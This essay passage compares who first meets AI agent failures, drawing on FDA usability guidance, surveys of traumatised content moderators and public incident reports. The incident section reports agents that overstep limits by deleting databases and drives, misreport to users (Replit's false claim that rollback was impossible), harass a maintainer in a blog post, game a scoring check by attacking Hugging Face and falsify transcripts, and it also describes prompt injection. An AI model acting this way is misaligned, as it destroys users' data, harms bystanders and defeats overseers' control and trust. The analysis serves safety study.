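Medical regulators already account for the difference between a product's makers and its users. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers the final test of whether people can use a device without dangerous mistakes. The guidance says the most important consideration is that participants represent the intended users. To reduce bias, the manufacturer's employees "should not serve as test participants" except in rare cases when every user must be an employee, as with specialised service staff.

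The guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Health professionals and the general public count as separate groups, as do adults and children. If a disease affects patients' sight or sense of touch, some participants should have those difficulties. Participants should get only the training that real users would get, which may be none.

The test is meant to reveal mistakes that participants don't notice. Observers should record whether someone completes a critical task, and not rely on the person's opinion of how it went. This would have caught the insecure code that the programmers were confident in. Participants also shouldn't think aloud during the final test, because people don't normally do that when using a device.

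Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a confusing screen causes one user in ten to make a dangerous mistake, the chance that at least one of 15 people makes it is

$$1-0.9^{15}\approx 0.79$$

If none of the 15 makes a mistake, the true rate of mistakes could still be as high as 18 per cent, by the exact version of the rule of three. But a test this small could easily reveal that half of all claimants misunderstand the agent's first question about their rent.

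The guidance is not legally binding and applies to medical devices, so it requires nothing of companies that make shopping or coding agents. The FDA revised it in August 2026. Research Collective, a consultancy that specialises in such tests, lists only new definitions and changes to terminology and documentation, with no changes to the advice on participants.

An AI company could follow the same approach without treating its agent as a medical device. To test a benefits agent, it might recruit one group of 15 claimants and another of 15 professional advisers. Its own engineers could still test a tool that only they will use, under the exception for service staff.

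### What an hour with an agent leaves out

Most of these experiments were short. The four shopping tasks in *Lost in Simulation* took 35 to 40 minutes altogether, and the developers in the Gemini experiment worked for an average of 144 minutes. People who use an agent for months may learn its weaknesses, or they may stop checking it because it has usually been right. Anthropic's logs contained signs of both among experienced users.

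The participants were playing customers, so they also had nothing of their own at stake if the agent cancelled the wrong flight. Real customers might be more careful, in which case the experiments overstate the failure rate. But someone trying to rebook a flight to a parent's funeral may be less patient and less clear than a paid volunteer following written instructions, so the experiments could also understate it.

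Attachment is even harder to reproduce. A person who has confided in a chatbot every evening for a year may follow advice they would question from a stranger. Researchers can't create that relationship in an afternoon, and encouraging it to see whether it does harm would be hard to justify. They could instead ask people who already have one to take part in a longer study.

The FDA recommends testing under real conditions when a simulation can't adequately show how people use a device. It also advises a gap between training and testing, sometimes of a day or more, because people forget what they have learned. For an AI agent, the gap might need to be much longer. If a benefits office takes six weeks to refuse a claim, a study as long as *Agents of Chaos* would end a month before the refusal arrived.

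## Surveys and interviews with workers who train AI agents or must work beside them

Some people work full-time with the material used to build AI, unlike volunteers in an experiment, who can go home after an hour with an agent. Data labellers sort and describe the text, pictures and video from which AI systems learn. Content moderators decide what a social media platform should remove, and their decisions can also become training data. Both are downstream workers, and they usually work for a contractor rather than the technology company.

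Most of the health research is about moderators, and little of it concerns AI agents, but moderation and data labelling overlap. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, note that Kenyan moderators also labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, as part of safety screening for ChatGPT. Rojas (2025), in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, quotes Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan labeller who described spending whole days looking at images of dead bodies and crime scenes. Training a model to write an autopsy report takes thousands of such images.

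Some training work is much milder. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a newer workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with advanced degrees. Someone who corrects a model's tax advice is unlikely to have to look at images of corpses. But as software takes over routine labelling, more of the work left for people is complex or disturbing, according to *Locating Risk* (2025).

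### Quotas, pay and secrecy

Equidem, a human rights organisation, interviewed 113 labellers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). Moderators in Colombia and Kenya said they had 7 to 12 seconds for each case and reviewed 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, according to *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*, Altiorem's summary of the report. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only 3 hours and 20 minutes, which is less than a working day. Some cases may take longer, workers may misremember, or they may have to look busy while they wait for cases. One moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues about refreshing an empty queue because the system also scored how busy people were.

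Bonuses can make up 70 per cent of a moderator's pay, so slowing down is expensive. Protecting workers can also cost money. One tool greys out part of an image, but a moderator said it hid details she needed and lowered her accuracy. The Orange dial painters similarly lost the cloths they wiped their brushes with, because wiping wasted paint.

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 Kenyan data workers, carried out with the 1,100-member Data Labelers Association. They had earned roughly $200 in the previous month from their main platform or employer. Six in ten found the work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future, probably in part because more than 1,000 workers had just lost their jobs after Meta ended a contract. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) found similar problems in a survey of 160 data workers in the United States.

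Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed African moderators, many of whom had moved abroad for jobs advertised as "customer service" or "translation" and learned what the work was only during training. Some then found that their work permits had expired, so they feared the police and could not visit home. Confidentiality agreements forbade them to name the client or describe what they saw. Infosperber's *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026) reports that nobody told moderators what their years of viewing were for.

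It is unclear how much the platforms' own staff knew. One former TikTok moderator said that when a client's representative visited, the project manager followed him even to the toilet so that workers couldn't speak to him. Another moderator, who had complained directly to a client, said nothing changed.

### Case reports and diagnoses for a lawsuit

The medical evidence includes single cases, as it did for radium. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history. After five years as a moderator, in which she had watched sexual assaults and paedophilia, she had daily panic attacks, intrusive images and an intense fear for her son's safety. Her fears matched what she had seen, which is better evidence of a link to her work than a diagnosis of anxiety alone would be.

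In Kenya, the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions in more than 140 former Facebook moderators. Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that lawyers filed the diagnoses in December 2024 in a case against Meta and its contractor Samasource. Kanyanya examined the moderators about a year after they stopped the work and found many still in a precarious emotional state, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*.

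A doctor's examination is stronger evidence than a questionnaire, and the delay suggests that the illness was more than short-term distress. But like Martland's list of dead radium workers, the diagnoses don't show how common the illness was, because they cover only moderators who joined the lawsuit. The moderators had also lost their jobs and were seeking compensation.

### Surveys of distress

Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries. They advertised in moderators' online groups and paid each person $15. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international entertainment company, without paying them for taking part. Both surveys used the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about distress in the past week. Each answer scores from 0 to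 4, and a total of 25 or more counts as severe distress.

| Group | People | Average score | Share scoring 20 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Former Meta moderators, Africa | 49 | 25.9 | 78% |
| Former TikTok moderators, Africa | 34 | 21.1 | 47% |
| Current TikTok moderators, Africa | 44 | 17.2 | 32% |
| Entertainment company's moderators | 160 | 10.7 | at most 24% |

Across the whole African sample, 55 per cent scored 20 or more. The paper gives 47 per cent as the figure for all TikTok moderators, but its counts show that this figure covers only former moderators. The share for both TikTok groups together is 38 per cent.

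The African sample could exaggerate the problem, because distressed people may be keener to answer a survey about distress. Suppose they were three times as likely to take part as other moderators. If *p* is the true share of moderators with a score of 20 or more, then

$$\frac{3p}{3p+(1-p)}=0.55 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.29$$

Nobody knows the real difference in willingness, so the true share could be anywhere in a wide range. The entertainment company's figure can be estimated more closely. Of the 160 people who answered, 39 had at least moderate distress. About 40 people didn't answer, so the share for the whole company would be about 20 per cent if none of them had that much distress and about 40 per cent if all of them did.

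Both studies found more distress among people who saw disturbing material more often. At the entertainment company, people exposed daily scored 4.7 points higher than those exposed less than monthly. In the African survey, each step up a seven-level frequency scale went with 0.9 more points, or about 5.4 points from the lowest level to the highest. The two samples' average scores differ by 11.2 points, so frequency of exposure probably explains no more than half of the gap. Pay, permits, unemployment and how people joined the survey could all contribute to the rest.

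Former TikTok moderators had worse scores than current ones, which Abdelkadir and colleagues take as a sign of lasting harm. The gap could also reflect the healthy worker effect, if the most distressed moderators were the ones who left. Unemployment also seems to matter, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points better than those who hadn't.

### The companies' evidence and replies

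*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) tracked 311 moderators at TaskUs, a moderation contractor, who had access to the company's resilience training. On a trauma scale from 10 to 50, the average score was 21.1 in the first three months and 21.2 after about a year. Burnout rose slightly. The researchers, who all worked for TaskUs, suggest that the training protected the moderators.

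The study had no control group, and only 131 people remained at the last survey. Some of the others had joined too late to take it, but some may have quit. The 131 had started with an average trauma score of 20.2, so the other 180 had started at about 21.8. The difference is small and could be chance, but it could also mean that people who were struggling were more likely to leave. TaskUs also screens applicants psychologically and tells them what the job involves, so its staff may differ from the moderators who thought they had applied to be translators.

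Meta responded to Equidem's findings by saying that it requires contractors to provide trained support on site around the clock, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms*. OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims. Remotasks, a data-labelling platform, pointed to an anonymous hotline. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, did not reply.

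Meta's requirement doesn't show what its contractors provided. All 15 moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed found their employers' wellness programmes unhelpful, and many feared that counsellors would tell managers what they said. One calculated that two therapists could see at most 42 people a day on a shift of more than 200. At the entertainment company, by contrast, 40 per cent said the service had improved their mental health. Such support may help when workers trust it.

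### How closely moderators resemble dial painters

Labellers most resemble the dial painters in how the harm reaches them. An engineer can train a filter on a million labelled images after looking at only a few, while the labellers have to look at every one. They do this for whole shifts, sometimes for years, and can't easily refuse when their pay depends on a quota and their visa depends on their employer.

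Some of the people who make AI also see the same material, which puts them in a similar position to the chemists who breathed in radium dust. AI companies employ red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into producing harmful output so that colleagues can prevent it. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recounts a talk at which four of Meta's red-teamers asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams". Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said their organisations rarely acknowledged the psychological toll.

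The evidence is much weaker than for radium. Radium stayed in the bones, where researchers could measure it decades later, but watching a video leaves nothing comparable to measure. Researchers have to ask workers how often they saw disturbing material, and workers in distress may remember more of it.

Distress is also far more common than bone sarcoma. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17.2 per cent of students had moderate to severe distress, so finding it in 24 per cent of moderators is far less conclusive than the painters' cluster of sarcomas. How distressed moderators appear also depends on the comparison group. The two surveys cite general-population averages of 9.9 and 4.7 on the same questionnaire, and the entertainment company's moderators scored close to the first average but well above the second.

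Contractors could supply much better data. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, reports that their software tracks keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time. Similar software could record which images each person saw and for how long, a far better measure of exposure than anyone had for the paint that radium dial painters swallowed. Payroll records could help researchers find former workers. Contractors could also phase in the exposure limits proposed in UNI Global Union's *Tech Workers Rising* one office at a time, so that researchers could compare offices with and without the limits, much as they compared painters hired before and after lip-pointing ended.

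### Employees who work beside agents

A labeller's trauma comes from producing AI and would happen even if the finished agent never made a mistake. We can therefore learn little from it about which of an agent's failures AI companies will miss. Employees who have to use or supervise an agent are exposed to its failures directly.

The largest survey of AI at work, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Melbourne Business School, over 32,000 of them were workers, and 58 per cent of those workers intentionally used AI in their jobs. The news site TechInformed reports that 66 per cent of the employees who used AI had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and that many had made mistakes at work as a result.

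The survey shows that unchecked use is widespread, but it may count someone who skipped a check once the same as someone who never checks. It also took place before agents were common at work, when most people were using chatbots. And people who use AI intentionally are not the closest parallel to the dial painters, who had no say in the method. A poll by the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, found that more than nine in ten respondents supported most of its proposed rules for AI at work, such as training and accountability, but it measured what workers want rather than what has happened to them.

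Good figures on how much time employees spend correcting agents, or on who takes the blame for errors, are hard to find. But checking could easily fall behind. Suppose an insurance clerk's agent drafts 200 letters a day, each takes two minutes to check, and the employer allows two hours for checking. The clerk can read 60 letters and must send the other 140 unread. If one letter in 100 contains a serious error, about seven letters with serious errors will go out unread under the clerk's name each five-day week.

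Content moderators already work beside automated systems, and some have lost money over those systems' judgements. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* (2026), a man from Tigray, in Ethiopia, describes software flagging ambiguous posts about the war in his homeland. He had to judge them quickly, and his ratings and bonus fell. A former colleague in the industry said that disagreeing with an automated quality check could also cut a worker's bonus. AlgorithmWatch found its sources partly through messaging groups, so their accounts don't show how common these losses are.

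If correcting a system costs a worker money, the worker has a reason to accept its output even when the output is wrong. Silent repair at an AI company at least fixes the error, but a worker under this pressure may leave the error in place, and the log will record that a person approved it.

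## Incident reports: agent failures met first by the public and first inside AI companies

When an agent destroys something its user can see, the user often tells other people. These accounts fill some of the gaps in company logs by describing what the user lost and what happened after the session ended. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many people ran the same agent without trouble.

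We can learn more about insiders from an incident if we ask who was using the agent, which of the five differences in exposure mattered most, and then whether the developer's staff could have met the same failure and whether they did. The last question is usually the hardest for outsiders to answer.

### Deleted databases and personal files

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze, when nothing on the live system was supposed to change.

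The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. This was wrong, and he recovered the data himself. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the function, which returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and reverses any changes to its database. Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge such statements.

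A Replit engineer could have suffered the same deletion, but would probably have known that the rollback existed. An engineer would also have been less likely to lose live data, because programmers commonly keep the live database separate from the copy they experiment on. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the two automatically. Replit also improved the rollback and began work on a mode in which the agent only plans. Replit's staff may have met this failure before Lemkin did, but the company took these steps only after it happened to him.

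Later that year a photographer and graphic designer in Greece lost everything on a drive while using Antigravity, Google's platform for building software with agents, to make a program that would sort his photographs by rating. He told The Register (*Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025) that he knew a little web code but was not a developer. Google had advertised the platform to hobbyists as well as professionals.

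He had switched on a mode that let the agent run commands without asking him. While clearing the project's temporary files, the agent erased his D drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin. He had copies of most of the files on another drive. A Google spokesperson said the company was investigating "what this developer encountered", but the man had told The Register that he wasn't a developer.

Agents from several companies have since deleted other people's files. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in California, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop tasks, to organise his wife's desktop. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photographs, including wedding pictures. His wife lost her photographs even though Davidov had made the request.

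In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that he lost his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law.

Two people who wrote to support forums were less fortunate. One had moved the Windows desktop folder to a second drive and was using the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor. According to *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D* (2026), the agent deleted the user's files and left only a few programming folders. Recovery software retrieved some files, but none would open, and a sample photograph contained only zeros. The other person described a similar loss in July 2026, in *Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive C:/*.

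| Person | What the agent deleted | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur (Lemkin) | Live business database | Restored with a rollback |
| Photographer in Greece | Entire D drive | Mostly survived on another drive |
| Venture capitalist (Davidov) | 15 years of family photographs | Restored through iCloud |
| Law professor (Baude) | A year of lecture notes and a syllabus | Restored through Dropbox |
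| Cursor forum user | More than 30 years of files | Recovered files would not open |
| Google forum user | Main C drive, including photographs and financial records | Decades of files lost, by the user's account |

The first four people recovered most or all of their data because a second copy existed, sometimes one they had given little thought to. The forum users had no usable copy. The failures look alike, so the size of the harm depended mainly on how susceptible people were and how well they could undo the damage.

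The table doesn't show that two-thirds of victims recover their files, because people who get their photographs back may be happy to tell the story as a warning, and people mostly write to a support forum when they still need help. Technical experience doesn't guarantee recovery. The Google forum user had lost months of source code along with the family photographs, and blamed default settings that let the agent run commands unsupervised.

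AI company staff could easily have met this failure, because an agent can delete the wrong folder during an ordinary task. Engineers' agents presumably clear temporary files many times a day, and some must occasionally clear too much. But engineers can usually restore a lost folder from the company's copy of their code, so they have little reason to mention it. Insiders and the public probably encounter the same error, but the harm depends on what else is on the drive.

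Closer supervision would not necessarily have helped. Fadilpašić (2026), in *I broke something*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or nearly 480 a second. A user who stopped the agent after five seconds would still have lost about 2,400 files. Limiting which folders the agent can reach, or keeping a backup it can't reach, would protect both beginners and experts.

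When one person at work gives an agent wide access, the agent can destroy what many others have made. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. If the report is accurate, the editors who lost months of work were in much the same position as Davidov's wife.

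Some of these accounts rely on what the agent wrote afterwards. The photographer, for instance, read in Antigravity's output that a command meant for the project folder had targeted the top level of the drive. This explanation may well be right, but Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, so an agent's explanation of its own error needs checking against the commands it ran.

### A safety director's inbox

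Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her posts about what followed. She had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so, but it began deleting them in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

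The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox. A language model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the shorter version left out her instruction to wait.

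Compaction is the likely but not certain cause. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's settings, but she thought she might have missed one.

Her weeks of practice are an example of the overlap problem on a single computer. None of the sessions that went well had included an inbox large enough to trigger compaction.

Yue's expertise helped her diagnose the failure and shut the agent down, but not foresee it. She called it a rookie mistake and said she had become overconfident. Fortune (2026) describes her as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day. That attention may discourage colleagues from publishing their own mistakes.

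The incident is evidence that experts can run into the same agent failures as the public when they use agents the way the public does. OpenClaw wasn't a Meta product, and Yue was sorting her own email, so she was closer to a consumer than an insider. A company that studied only its employees' work would have missed what happened to her, but it could find similar cases by asking staff what they do with agents at home.

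### A bystander attacked in writing

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, free Python software for drawing charts. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement, and he turned it down. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

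The agent's anonymous operator later came forward, and Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's account. By this account, the operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work, then supervised it with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to answer without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before publication.

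A file defining the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down, but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions may become more dangerous during use.

It is uncertain how much the agent did without direction. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that it wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human pretended to be an agent. The strongest evidence that the agent acted without direction is the pace. The offer of code, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent produced posts of around 1,000 words faster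 than a person could have researched and written them. But the operator is anonymous, could have invented the file and had a reason to play down their part.

Shambaugh could not stop the exposure. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations he had never said or written. Shambaugh reports that the site admitted AI had fabricated them.

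Staff at an AI company could run an agent with a blog, a combative personality and almost no supervision, but they would have little reason to in their normal work. An engineer who needs working code is also likely to look at what the agent produced. This failure therefore seems less likely than an accidental deletion in ordinary internal use.

A company might not have found it by watching its customers either. The operator switched between models from several companies, so none could see everything the agent was doing. Each company's logs might have contained only harmless-looking coding requests and a few paragraphs of an angry blog post.

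### Agents that take instructions from strangers

Planted instructions can hijack an agent, as they did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. According to Anthropic's guidance for Cowork, this can happen only if the agent can read material from outside the sources its user trusts and can also do something that could harm the user.

A shopping agent reads sellers' pages, which may contain hidden instructions, and can spend the customer's money. An engineer's agent can also take consequential actions, but if it reads only the company's own code, it normally doesn't encounter text from outsiders. Exposure to such text is therefore the main difference, though staff whose agents search the web or install other people's software are exposed to hidden instructions too.

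Incident reports are probably a poor guide to how often this happens, since hardly anyone in that experiment recognised the attack. A customer who receives the wrong item or overpays might blame a confusing website rather than the agent. Companies would do better to test agents against hostile pages than to wait for customers to notice an attack.

### Agents that left their test environments

The most serious known failures of control began inside AI companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it the first publicly known case of an autonomous system of agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

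The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known software flaws. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent model that existed only inside the company.

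OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents, more than half, then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The great majority of the agents OpenAI launched did not join the discussion, since the 1,200 would be 6 per cent of the total even if it launched only 20,000.

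The trouble started largely because some test questions asked agents to exploit flaws that could not be exploited in the required way, which the test's designers had not realised. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked. They spent much of their effort trying to get round a check that OpenAI had never built.

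The agents' recorded reasoning included the fact that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A lack of information about the limits of the job therefore doesn't explain the attack, and describing those limits more clearly might not have prevented it.

Other companies had incidents too, so faulty procedures at OpenAI alone can't explain all these cases. In August 2026, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an article on the website of US congressman Ted Lieu's office, noted recent disclosures of security incidents involving AI systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In Meta's case, a model still in development hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company had misconfigured the model's internet access. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* adds Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, to the companies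 whose agents had broken out of containment.

These incidents are the best evidence for relying on insiders. The companies encountered the failures before making the models involved generally available, and at least one then changed its plans. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

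People inside OpenAI met milder versions of the failure before the attack on Hugging Face, but these early warnings did not protect bystanders. OpenAI's technical report on the attack lists two earlier events. In May, agents used an internal system to communicate in ways the company did not expect, and in early July they caused an outage in the same system. The attack followed within days of the outage.

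### Why these failures appeared inside first

People inside AI companies have stronger models than the public does, and the July attack involved one that no customer could use. In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* predicted that companies would apply their most capable systems to their own work first, with different safeguards and permissions from those of the public versions. It also suggested that companies might never release some systems. The public could then encounter those systems' failures only as bystanders.

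Companies also give agents tasks that few customers would. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, which is sensible to learn before releasing them. Someone planning a holiday with an agent gives it no reason to study how another computer system works.

Long runs add to the risk that OpenAI identified in persistent models. The agents in the July attack worked for days, while a customer who uses an agent for ten minutes gives it far less time to try something unusual after the obvious methods fail.

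The number of agents may have mattered most. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to contact the others. The figure is invented, but it shows the effect of scale. With one agent the failure would almost never occur. With 20,000, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{20{,}000}\approx 0.86$$

One agent's success can affect many others. In July a single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 agents joined it within a few hours. Most people with personal accounts run only one agent at a time, so they could not have encountered this failure, however careless they were.

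In these cases insiders resemble the X-ray pioneers more than the radium chemists, because they are exposed earliest and most heavily. The main difference is that X-rays burned the pioneers' own hands, while the damage in July was to another company.

People who build security software dispute that the failures were new. Snehal Antani, the chief executive of Horizon3.ai, told Axios that in 2019 his company's prototype moved beyond a co-founder's home network, where it was running, and began scanning other systems. He accused the large AI companies of "fear-mongering". At Armadin, another security company, an agent tried to leave the virtual machine hosting a simple exercise.

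He seems to be right that an agent doesn't need the most advanced model to stray outside its test, since a goal, some hacking tools and a mistake in the setup can be enough. But both companies were developing agents to test security, so their staff were makers too, and each example involved one agent rather than hundreds cooperating. These earlier cases weaken the idea that the leading AI companies discover such failures first, but they support the broader idea that people who develop and test agents do.

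Part of the cause is also present in public use, because customers often give agents impossible tasks, such as getting a refund that the seller's rules don't allow or repairing a file that is beyond repair. An agent that keeps trying could do damage even with ordinary permissions, for example by sending the seller dozens of false complaints. Individuals are unlikely to run hundreds of coordinated agents soon, though businesses might.

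### What gets reported

Public reports come disproportionately from people with an audience. Lemkin, Davidov and Yue all had large enough followings for their stories to spread, and Baude is a professor at a famous university. The photographer in Greece did not want his full name online, in case the story became a controversy about Google. People who share his fear and have no followers may not report their incidents at all.

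Public reports are also more likely to cover harm that is obvious at once. Everyone in the table of deleted files could see that something was missing and could connect the loss to an agent's output. The table has no case like that of a claimant who learns six weeks later that a benefits office has refused a claim. The scarcity of delayed harms in the news is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

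The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, has the same problems as the reports it draws on. Its entry on Davidov's photographs, *Claude Cowork Allegedly Deleted Folder Containing 15 Years of Family Photos*, presents the story as an allegation, which is prudent because the main source is Davidov. Its page *Summer Yue* lists one report of her case and describes an attempt to delete her emails, whereas Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds. Counting entries would not give a reliable number of incidents, and the descriptions don't always show how much harm each one did.

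Some stories may be exaggerated or even staged. Within two hours of the Matplotlib story going viral, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which gave at least one person a way to profit from the attention. Shambaugh thinks the creator was more likely an opportunist than the agent's operator. Exaggeration or staging is still a possibility to consider for any incident known only through an anonymous account.

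AI companies have more control over what outsiders learn about their failures. The July attack had a victim outside OpenAI, which would have made it hard to keep secret. A failure that damages only a company's own files is much easier to leave out of the public record. Fortune (2026) reported that after the attack became known, executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it. OpenAI promised a technical report after its review, and later published one.

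Bringing in METR made the account more credible, but OpenAI could still cut non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admits it worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though METR stands by its conclusions.

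The investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts, too much to read, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents in the incident had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated. Access to an agent's log helps insiders less when the log is too long for a person to read or the agent has altered it.

Companies sometimes have a reason to publicize their failures. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement looked like publicity first and an admission of fault second. An agent that can break into another company shows how capable its model is, so a company might be more willing to publish a spectacular failure than a dull one, such as an agent that keeps misreading its recruiters' spreadsheets. If so, the public record would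 make insiders' experience look more extreme, and less like everyone else's, than it is.

These biases probably exaggerate the contrast between severe failures inside companies and small ones outside. OpenAI had recordings of what its agents did, and METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits to investigate them. If a hobbyist's agent broke into a business, the business might blame a human hacker, and the hobbyist might never find out. But the biases can't explain the whole contrast, because customers did not have the internal model, and few could have run tens of thousands of agents at once.

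An agent that belongs to a member of the public is also much harder to trace. OpenAI could identify the experiment that produced the July attack and give investigators the transcripts. Shambaugh learned how MJ Rathbun worked only because its operator came forward, and even then he had no activity logs to check the operator's account against.
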